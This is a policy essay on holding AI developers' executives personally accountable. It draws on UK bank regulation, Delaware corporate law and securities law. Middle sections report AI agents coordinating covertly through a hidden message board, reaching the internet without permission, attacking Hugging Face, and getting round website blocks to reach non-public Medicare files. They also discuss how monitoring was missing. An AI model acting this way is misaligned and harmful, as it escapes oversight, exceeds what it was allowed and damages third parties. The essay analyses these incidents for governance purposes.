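The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) set Carlos Abarca's penalty at £116,600, reduced by 30% to £81,620 because he agreed to settle early. The misconduct period ran from 7 March 2016, when the regime began for banks, until TSB's migration. TSB had paid a joint penalty of £48.65 million to the two regulators in December 2022.

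The PRA relied on the conduct rule that requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to make his part of the business comply, rather than on the duty of responsibility, in its case against Abarca. The two standards are very similar, so the case is a useful guide. But because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. Macfarlanes also points out that the PRA criticised Abarca's own conduct, so the case does not establish when a manager is liable for his subordinates' failings.

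The PRA expected Abarca to press a question that was not especially technical, which was how the supplier knew it was ready. When engineers say that a test environment is secure, an AI safety officer could likewise ask how they know.

### OpenAI's warnings between May and July 2026

Applying the British test to the break-in at Hugging Face is only an illustration, and it can't establish that anyone was at fault. Nearly everything public about who knew what comes from OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did but not the company's own investigation process, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

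OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without open internet access. Some of them found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, estimate that about 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published the sequence of warnings in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

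| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and some agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and to an evaluation | On-call staff, who advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After the shared service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Incident responders; their leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages |
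| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Unclear who approved this |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in | Security staff, then executives |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A regulator would also have to ask whether a particular manager should have acted.

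Suppose all this happened at Northgate, and the law required a developer to keep models under test out of other people's systems. The breach would be obvious, but it would be harder to establish who was responsible. Marsh's statement of responsibilities requires her written approval to restart a training run after a safety stop, but her lawyer would point out that these were evaluations. The regulator would reply that another line makes her responsible for internal use of unreleased models, including what networks they can reach. The responders who handled the failure on 5 July might work for Daniel Osei, the security chief. If neither Marsh's statement nor Osei's covered the decision to resume testing, the regulator would start by assuming that both were responsible for it.

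Marsh might truthfully say that she knew nothing until 20 July. The regulator would then ask why her system for collecting warnings had not picked up the internal team's observation in May. A reasonable system might well have missed one odd message in a huge volume of test data.

The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. Whoever was on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. Marsh can't be awake at all hours, so somebody else must be able to make such decisions, but she should have told them what behaviour required a stop and when to wake her. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If Northgate lacked such rules in June, Marsh would struggle to defend the omission, because they take little effort to write.

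By 5 July, responders had evidence of a serious intrusion inside the company. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and began repairs the same day, which looks like competent work. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access again. Anyone asked to approve the restart could have asked what the agents had been doing with that access and whether they could do it again. Abarca made a similar mistake when he accepted that a system was ready without enough evidence.

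The regulator would also look for steps that Marsh could have taken earlier, such as monitoring the evaluations. OpenAI already had automated systems reading its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates what the earlier monitoring would have done, since OpenAI expanded and improved it after the incident. But a manager who already uses a safeguard in one part of the business needs a good reason for leaving it out of a more dangerous part. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some other protections to measure what the models could really do, but monitoring would not have interfered with the measurement in the same way.

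Removing impossible tasks was another option. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. But before July, few people would have guessed that leaving unsolved problems in a test could lead to a break-in at another company, so I would give this omission little weight.

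Marsh's best defence is that the agents used previously unknown flaws, in an environment that the company had tested. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. This defence would help her a good deal for May and somewhat for 27 June, but much less for the restart, because by then the agents had shown that they could defeat the controls. An investigator with the company's emails might reach a different conclusion on any of these dates.

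### The Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered another breach when it reviewed older training incidents after July. In June, its researchers had given an internal model a question about public spending on medicines. An agent got round repeated blocks on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and reached non-public files. OpenAI has said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

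The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the breach itself. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the agent reached the statistics on 18 June, OpenAI found out in August, and the company told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that staff checked that inbox, which often received hoaxes, once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in November, shows that OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August and that the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

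Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (Associated Press, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). In October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

The British openness rule concerns what a manager tells her regulator, so it does not fit this case exactly, because Services Australia, which runs the portal, was the victim and not Northgate's regulator. Suppose instead that Northgate had an AI regulator and that Marsh was responsible for telling it about incidents. On 12 August she would have to ask herself whether the regulator would reasonably expect to hear that a model had entered a foreign government's system. It's hard to see how the answer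 could be no. The FCA's rules for firms also require immediate notice when a firm has information which reasonably suggests that a serious matter may have occurred. Under a similar rule, Northgate could not wait until it had finished its investigation.

OpenAI had shown in July that it could move faster. It told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the break-in, and told the public the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced an attack, so OpenAI had an obvious person to call and a reason to hurry. Nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened. An openness rule is most useful in a case like that, when the company faces no immediate consequences for staying silent.

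A company that reports every suspicion will send out false alarms, and publishing details before a website's owner has fixed it could help other attackers. In September, OpenAI adopted a reporting framework that puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track", though it aims to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible". Such caution is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but it doesn't explain a delay of about four weeks in privately telling the owner.

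The rule could also discourage companies from looking for old incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review, and a manager who expects to be punished for whatever such a review finds may prefer not to order one. British law reduces this problem, because failing to look can be a failure to take reasonable steps, but doesn't remove it. A regulator could help by being much more lenient about incidents that a company finds and promptly reports than about incidents the regulator learns of from somebody else.

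### Where the test strains

What counts as reasonable usually depends on what other competent people do, and financial firms have detailed guidance to compare themselves with. For example, when the FCA considers a penalty for weak controls against money laundering, it looks at whether the firm followed industry-written guidance. A manager who followed the guidance has a good argument that their steps were reasonable, but would need to explain a decision to ignore it.

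AI developers have no settled equivalent for testing a dangerous model. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. A manager at any of these companies could say that her precautions were normal for the industry, and she might be right. A regulator could reasonably decide that normal wasn't good enough, but fining her for missing a standard that nobody had announced would be unfair. Published guidance would be much better than none, even if it was rough and changed every few months.

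Hindsight is a problem in any inquiry after an accident. OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying article that they "should have". The difference in wording may be accidental, but a manager's liability can depend on whether the signals could have triggered an earlier response or should have.

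A regulator can reduce the problem by working out how a decision looked at the time. Suppose that stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have cost $200,000 in lost time, and that a break-in at another company would do $100 million of damage. On those figures, stopping is worth it if the chance of a break-in is more than one in 500. On-call staff who see hundreds of strange alerts, nearly all harmless, might honestly have put the chance lower than that, but nobody sensible would have done so after the discoveries of 5 July.

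These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. But the calculation makes people argue about the cost of a precaution and the risk as it appeared at the time. Without it, a reviewer who knows that the attack happened will tend to assume it was always likely.

The test also assumes that people make the important decisions, but no employee approved the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that one agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, and went ahead after another agent sent it a message saying "GO". It would make little sense to ask whether that was a reasonable delegation, so the regulator would have to judge the earlier decisions people made about the tasks, network access and monitoring.

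Managers will also depend on AI to supervise AI. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine in a short time, and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. A manager can't personally check everything a monitoring system reads, but she can have someone plant known violations in the data and count how many the system catches. If nobody has ever tested the system this way, relying on it is much like relying on a supplier's word.

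The FCA has considered some of this in the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills. It appeared on 6 July 2026, according to CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026). When the FCA announced the review, it described its reliance on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty as critical to keeping pace with AI, so it has some interest in finding that the regime works.

Mills concluded that the overall framework "remains sound" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026). According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent to the review wanted to change the accountability model. That is fairly strong evidence that the industry can tolerate the regime, though firms were unlikely to ask for a tougher one.

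According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail* (2026), Mills considered the regime robust where AI supports human decisions, but was less certain of this as systems act more independently. He recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies when decisions are spread across several systems. He also wanted firms to monitor outcomes continuously instead of validating a model once. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects this clarification, along with a publication on good and poor practice that the FCA has planned for later in 2026.

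Mills had also asked what "reasonable steps" means when a firm's model contains parts that the firm did not build, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog that covers pricing models. The TSB case suggests that the manager must at least get her own assurance about what a supplier provides. But a bank that builds a product on a frontier model can't inspect how the developer trained it, and often has little bargaining power to demand evidence. Its manager may have to limit what the model can do or decline to use it for some decisions, because those are the steps within her control.

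## Investigating and punishing individuals

A regulator that suspects a manager of failing to take reasonable steps has to find out what she knew and when, and she may have reason to withhold that information. The FCA and the PRA can therefore demand documents, appoint investigators and compel people to attend interviews, according to LexisNexis' *PRA investigations, enforcement and discipline*. A court can punish someone who refuses without a reasonable excuse as if they were in contempt. The regulators can also make a firm commission a report from an outside expert.

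METR and Redwood Research had none of these powers when they looked into the Hugging Face break-in, and had to depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

A regulator that finds misconduct can publish a censure, fine the person, suspend or restrict their approval, or ban them from some or all work in the industry. Unlike dismissal from one job, a ban applies at every financial firm in the country.

### Working out a fine

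The FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual updates* (2026) describes how the FCA calculates a person's fine. The FCA takes away any profit the person made from the misconduct and adds a disciplinary amount based on how serious the misconduct was, on a scale of five levels, and what the person earned from the job during it. The FCA then checks that the total is proportionate, adjusts it for aggravating or mitigating facts, raises it if it is too small to deter, and gives a discount for settling early.

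Suppose an executive earned £500,000 a year from her job and her misconduct lasted two years. If the FCA sets the disciplinary amount at 20% of her £1 million income, she owes £200,000. A 30% discount for settling, which the PRA gave Carlos Abarca in the TSB case, reduces this to £140,000. If she also made £50,000 from the misconduct, she pays that in full as well, because the discount does not apply to profits.

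The FCA can reduce a fine that would cause serious hardship. At present it is likely to do so only if paying over three years would push the person's yearly income after tax below £14,000 and their capital below £16,000. In June 2026 it proposed raising these limits to £21,000 and £24,000.

Share awards earned during the misconduct count as income, but under the June proposals those earned earlier would not. A founder of an AI company might draw a modest salary and hold billions in shares from its early years, so a fine based on income could be trivial. The FCA also proposes to make clear that it can raise any fine that is too small to deter a wealthy person. An AI regulator would need that power from the start.

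A fine deters much less if someone else pays it. The FCA's rules forbid a firm from paying an employee's fine or insuring against it, though insurance can cover defence costs. Managers may also need insurance against civil claims. Kennedys' *SM&CR reform*, written partly for insurers, warns that managers could face such claims if badly kept statements of responsibilities contribute to a loss.

### Appeals and the criminal offence

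Anyone who disputes the FCA's decision can take it to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that considers the evidence for itself. In 2021 the FCA tried to ban Markos Markou, who ran a small mortgage broker, and fine him £25,000. The Tribunal asked the FCA to reconsider the ban and directed that there be no fine. The Court of Appeal then upheld the ban and set the fine at £10,000. The case ended in July 2025, after the Supreme Court refused to hear it.

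According to Compliance Monitor's *Tribunal rebuffs Jes Staley's challenge against ban but grants fine reduction*, the Tribunal's Judge Timothy Herrington found in an earlier case, Forsyth, that the FCA's investigation had "fallen well below" the expected standard.

Senior bankers can also go to prison for causing their bank to fail. Parliament created the offence in 2013, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Prosecutors must prove that the manager made or failed to prevent a decision that caused the bank to fail, knew at the time that it might, and behaved far below the standard reasonably expected in that job. Nobody appears to have been charged since the offence came into force in 2016. Few British banks have failed in that time, and a failure is usually hard to blame on a single decision.

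### Jes Staley

The best-known case under the regime concerns Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 over his response to a letter from a whistleblower, whom he had tried to identify, but he kept his job.

The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) describes the second case. Staley approved a letter that Barclays sent to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The letter claimed that the two were not close and that their contact had ended well before Staley joined the bank. The FCA obtained hundreds of emails, in which Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two had been in touch days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

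In October 2023 the FCA published its decision to ban Staley from senior roles in finance and fine him £1.8 million. He appealed, and on 26 June 2025 the Tribunal upheld the ban. It found that he knew the letter was inaccurate and had recklessly misled the FCA, breaking the rules on integrity, openness and disclosure, according to Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles*, the Tribunal would also have expected someone the regulators had already investigated to be especially careful with the wording. It cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld his deferred shares after the FCA's decision.

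The FCA had to compare a letter with some emails, but it did not have to show that Barclays had lost money or that Staley had managed it badly. An AI executive who approved a misleading letter about a model's test results would probably be much easier to punish than one who had tested the model carelessly. But the regulator would need to get emails showing that the letter was misleading. The Tribunal found that when Staley gave Barclays his account, he had no reason to believe the emails in his case would come out.

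In a similar recent case, the FCA wants to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for allegedly not telling the FCA about an American regulator's investigation and about frozen bank accounts in Venezuela. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that he has taken the case to the Tribunal.

### How often it happens

The numbers in the table are small. The first row comes from an information request by the consultancy Bovill, reported in Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. The second comes from the FCA's answer to a later request, and the third from the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025).

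| Period | Investigations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to about 2023 | 64 opened under the regime | 1 enforcement action; over half still open |
| January 2022 to autumn 2024 | 30 closed, all into senior managers | 2 fines or censures; 28 with no formal action |
| 2016 to July 2025 | 98 opened for suspected conduct rule breaches, at any rank | 8 fines, 6 of them with bans; 22 still open |

The eight fines exclude some that the FCA had decided on but that the individuals had appealed or could still appeal. The PRA has a few more cases. The Bank of England, including the PRA, had 15 individuals under investigation at the end of 2022 and five at the end of 2025.

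The PRA's January 2024 fine of Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, was only the third concluded case against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. No published fine appears to rest on the duty of responsibility, which Parliament designed specifically for senior managers. Ashurst's *Will the SMF duty of responsibility by shelved* (2023) questions whether the duty serves any useful purpose. Regulators can usually rely on the conduct rules instead, without proving a breach by the firm.

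That explains why one power goes unused, and timing partly explains why so few cases of any kind succeed. Most firms joined the regime only in December 2019, and in its early years most FCA investigations into individuals concerned conduct from before the regime began. Since 2022 the FCA has punished people 26 times under the old rules, so the figures for the new regime understate how often the FCA acts.

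The FCA also chose its cases badly. Its chair, Ashley Alder, told a House of Lords committee that the enforcement team had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door", as HSF Kramer (2024) reports. The chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wanted only a third of cases to end without action, but 93% of cases against senior managers ended that way.

The cases were slow as well. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) reports that the 101 investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 took 62 months on average. In that time, witnesses can forget and the manager can retire. The FCA has since become faster, and HSF Kramer's *FCA Enforcement* mentions five investigations that reached a public outcome in under 16 months.

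The regulator presumably also lost some cases because Parliament left it with the burden of proof. But it also chooses how hard to pursue individuals. The FCA says the regime is not "primarily an enforcement tool" and uses it mostly in everyday supervision. Britain's competition regulator made a different choice, adopting a new strategy in 2019. It has had 26 company directors disqualified since then, after only three before, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Power Without Responsibility* (2024).

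An AI regulator could not expect many cases, even if it were keen to bring them. The FCA opened 24 investigations into senior managers between January 2022 and autumn 2024, and about 70,000 people held such posts in 2020, the last year for which it has given a figure. At that rate, a regulator overseeing ten developers with five approved managers each would open an investigation about once every 160 years. Frontier developers would presumably attract much closer attention than most firms the FCA regulates. Still, managers could not rely on past cases to learn what the regulator expected, so it would have to tell them in advance.

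### What a developer can do to its own officer

A developer can remove its safety officer, cut her pay, cancel shares she has not yet received, or publish a finding against her. It can do this within a week, on evidence that would not satisfy a tribunal. Barclays' decision on Staley's deferred shares cost him roughly £700,000, more than regulators fined him in 2018.

Companies seldom seem to use these powers on people at the top, though. British financial firms must tell the FCA when they discipline staff for breaking the conduct rules. They reported more than 15,000 incidents in the three years to late 2024, and only 96 concerned senior managers, according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses 'suspiciously' low*. Senior managers are a small minority of staff, but 0.6% is still very low for firms that know a regulator may check.

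Investigating or punishing a safety officer is even harder when the officer is a founder. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers were both co-founders, and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no penalty for breaking it. The chief executive would have to punish a colleague he had built the company with. If he refused, the directors could act, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle replace most of the directors, but no outsider can force the chief executive, the directors or the trust to act.

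There is no clear public example of an AI developer penalising a senior executive for a safety failure. The nearest is OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Management told staff that the dismissal was not about safety practices. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

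Like the second Staley case, the Altman dispute was about candour. Staley's case ended with a published judgment by people outside Barclays who had read the emails, whereas the Altman dispute ended with a change of directors, and outsiders still can't tell who was right. A board's power to punish a founder is weak if using it could make staff leave, even if the board has full legal authority.

### What an outside sanction adds

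Rare fines do little to change a rich executive's incentives. Suppose again that a three-month delay would cut the value of Helen Marsh's Northgate shares by $20 million. If rushing the release carries a one in 20 chance of a $1 million fine, the fine costs her $50,000 on average, far less than she would lose from the delay.

The Mills Review, as Simmons & Simmons summarise it, treats the regime as a check on firms that would otherwise pursue growth at all costs and regard penalties as a "priced risk". A company can set money aside for a fine much more easily than an executive can plan for a ban from her profession, and a ban would also separate a founder from the company she had built. Being investigated is itself a punishment, for the innocent as well as the guilty, and firms told the FCA about its effect on people's careers and wellbeing.

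Outside bodies can also punish people who have left their employer. Regulators announced all the penalties against Abarca, Hunter and Staley after they had left, except Staley's first fine. An outside decision can push an employer to act as well. Barclays withheld the shares only after the FCA had issued its decision.

Punishments can become too rare to deter managers. Several firms told the FCA that it had punished too few people and that the threat was fading. Their complaint is more convincing because firms have little reason to want their own managers punished.

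### The scapegoat objection

Punishing a named person can let others avoid blame. After an accident, Northgate's board could dismiss Marsh, express regret, and put the same pressure on her successor.

The Wyelands case looks a little like this. The PRA censured the bank but did not fine it, because it was winding down and short of funds. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* notes that Hunter received no such special treatment and paid £118,808. However, he had at various times done some or all of the work of the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the finance chief, so the PRA was not singling out a subordinate. It later acted against a non-executive director as well, partly for failing to make inquiries he should have made, according to the Bank of England's *PRA takes action against former Notified Non-Executive Director of Wyelands Bank Plc*.

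TSB was punished too, and paid almost 600 times as much as Abarca. But Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* points out that he shared some of his responsibilities with another senior manager, whose part does not feature in the PRA's findings. There may have been good reasons for that, but the published case holds only one manager responsible for work that two were supposed to oversee. An AI regulator that acted against only one of two responsible managers ought to explain why.

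Most firms thought that individual and collective responsibility worked well together, but some told the FCA that managers who fear punishment may protect themselves instead of cooperating. A safety officer at an AI developer might similarly spend time writing defensive emails instead of testing models.

The scapegoat problem also exists without a regulator, and is probably worse. When a company dismisses its own officer, nobody outside can check that it blamed the right person. A regulator has to ask what steps the officer took. If Marsh had asked for more computing power to test the model and the chief executive had refused by email, that email would be her best defence and would give the regulator a reason to investigate him. If Northgate dismissed her with a generous settlement and a confidentiality clause, the email might never come out.

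## Legal duties AI executives already have

If Northgate quietly dismissed Helen Marsh after a disaster, people outside the company could still go to court, and some of them could sue her or her former colleagues personally. AI executives therefore already face some personal legal risk, but the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that frontier developers face "almost none of the accountability we demand of far less dangerous activities". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants developers to pay for catastrophes, such as an event that kills 100 people, without victims having to prove carelessness. Under its proposal, only companies would pay, not their executives.

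Under American negligence law, an executive can already be liable for harm she personally helped to cause. Victims usually focus on the employer, which has far more money, and they would struggle to prove who did what inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei, in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, wants to keep this kind of liability alongside new regulation, but he too writes about companies rather than executives. Company, charity, securities and consumer law apply more directly to the people in charge.

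### The duty of oversight

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so Delaware law determines the duties of their directors and officers. The duty of oversight comes from the 1996 Caremark case. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders wanted the directors to repay the loss. The judge said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He called a claim that directors failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

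Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted, directors act in bad faith and are liable if they made no real effort to set up such a system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more likely to succeed. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The company had passed government inspections, but the court thought food safety was "mission critical" for a business that made only ice cream, and let the case go ahead. The case settled for $60 million.

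Anthropic's directors could hardly argue that the safety of its models is a side issue, because the company has warned investors that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But they have a better defence than Blue Bell's directors had. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. After an accident, shareholders would want to know what the committee had heard and how it had responded.

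In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must gather information about their own areas and report serious warnings to their superiors. A chief executive's area is the whole company. A few weeks later the judge dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem, which also ended the case against Fairhurst.

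Marsh would therefore owe Northgate a duty to collect and pass on safety warnings even without a written statement of responsibilities. It is less clear whether the post alone gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer the same duty, since the company's policy describes him only as a designated member of staff. A chief science officer who also holds the post very probably owes it.

### Why these claims rarely succeed

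In Britain, a regulator can punish a manager for carelessness, whereas Delaware shareholders have to show that she knew she was neglecting her duty. Suppose Northgate had received the warnings OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in and responded the same way. Resuming the tests two days after a serious intrusion may have been unreasonable, but people who try to fix a problem and fail are not usually acting in bad faith.

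Shareholders normally sue on the company's behalf, so they must first persuade a judge that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. They also usually need to show a breach of law, because Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly. California's SB 53 may help shareholders, since a developer that ignores its published safety framework now breaks a statute.

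A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and since 2022 it has been able to do the same for senior officers in some cases. It cannot excuse bad faith, but insurance often covers settlements of such claims. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders accused the directors of having no proper system for overseeing safety. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

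### Public benefit status and the Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), few listed companies have this status and those that do are much smaller than Anthropic, so there is little experience to draw on.

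The status mainly protects directors. If they delay a release for safety reasons and the share price falls, they have met their duty as long as the decision was informed, disinterested and not wholly irrational. But the law equally protects directors who weigh the interests and decide to release. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, which matters at a company where each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion.

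The people Anthropic promises to benefit cannot sue over how its directors balance competing interests. Only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted. If it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, while 2% of the company would cost roughly $30 billion. Going public has made it much easier to sue, although the new shareholders are more likely to complain that Anthropic is too cautious than that it is reckless.

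Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors are normally accountable to shareholders because shareholders elect them, can remove them and can sue them. The trust's trustees choose four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them without proving bad faith. These four owe the same legal duties as the other directors.

To get rid of the Trust, Anthropic would need all seven co-founders to agree and a majority of voting shareholders to support them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A trustee who wanted to replace directors over a safety decision would have to consider that the Trust could be removed this way.

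Shareholders sue powerful founders in Delaware mostly over control and money. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) mentions current cases against Cloudflare's founders, who tried to increase their voting power after the company went public, and over Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. A safety failure that did not hurt the share price would give few shareholders a reason to sue.

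### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. When it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025, it needed to satisfy Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. That October they agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions that included these:

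- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of account.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand safeguards, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
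- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and not on the board of the business, but he may attend the latter's meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than any duty on Anthropic's directors, who must weigh profit against safety. The third condition gives the committee more power than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

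These conditions have legal backing, even without anything like a senior manager regime. OpenAI can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but it cannot properly abandon the conditions without going back to the attorneys general. An academic told Fortune (2026) that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement should its structure make it hard to go public at a good price.

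The conditions contain little about individuals. The attorneys general could take the Foundation to court if it betrayed its charitable purpose, and charity directors who breach their duties can be personally liable. But no regulator assessed Kolter's suitability as the FCA does for the chair of a large bank, and the conditions set no standard for how carefully the committee must examine a model. OpenAI also does not need the attorneys general's permission to release a model. The arrangement exists only because OpenAI started as a charity, so it does not apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

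### What a listing adds

Lying to investors is illegal whether or not a company is listed on a stock exchange. Elizabeth Holmes went to prison for defrauding investors in Theranos, a blood-testing company that never sold shares to the public. Anthropic's leaders took on several further duties when the company listed on 19 November 2026.

Before a company sells shares to the public, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, read its draft registration statement and can ask it to substantiate claims or explain risks more fully, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). An early draft of Anthropic's statement claimed "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but the public version did not. The lawyer who compared the drafts for the Legal 500 infers that SEC staff objected, though their letters were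 not yet public. If so, they could presumably make a company drop a boast about safety too. But the SEC does not judge whether the models are safe, and Anthropic has to state on the document's cover that the SEC has not approved the shares or the accuracy of the document.

If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company, its directors and the executives who signed. The company has almost no defence. An individual can avoid liability by proving that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. This defence closely resembles the British reasonable steps test as Parliament first intended it in 2013, with the burden of proof on the manager.

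Buyers can recover only losses below the offering price of $83. If a concealed safety failure came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to $63, the loss would be $20 a share, or up to $19.6 billion on the 980 million shares sold. If the shares instead fell from $111, roughly where they opened, to $90, investors could recover nothing this way. They would have to rely on the general rule against securities fraud, which requires them to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless.

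Once a company is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They certify that:

1. They have read the report.
2. As far as they know, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission.
3. They are responsible for controls that bring important information to them, and have evaluated whether those controls work.

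An executive who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the offence is wilful. The requirement to certify that controls work is the most useful for AI safety, although executives don't have to certify that their models are safe. If Northgate were listed, and its engineers understood a serious break-in weeks before the chief executive heard about it, he would have to explain why he had certified that its controls worked.

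### Misleading statements about safety

Boeing provides the best precedent for a legal case about safety. According to the SEC, after the first 737 MAX crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg reassured the public about an aircraft that Boeing already knew had a safety problem. In 2022 Muilenburg agreed to pay $1 million and Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC punished them for misleading investors because it has no power over aircraft design. It can also ask a court to bar someone from running a listed company, which is the closest American equivalent to the British ban.

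Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Such a promise is hard to sue over because courts tend to treat general assurances as sales talk, and a promise that was sincere when made is not a lie if the company later breaks it.

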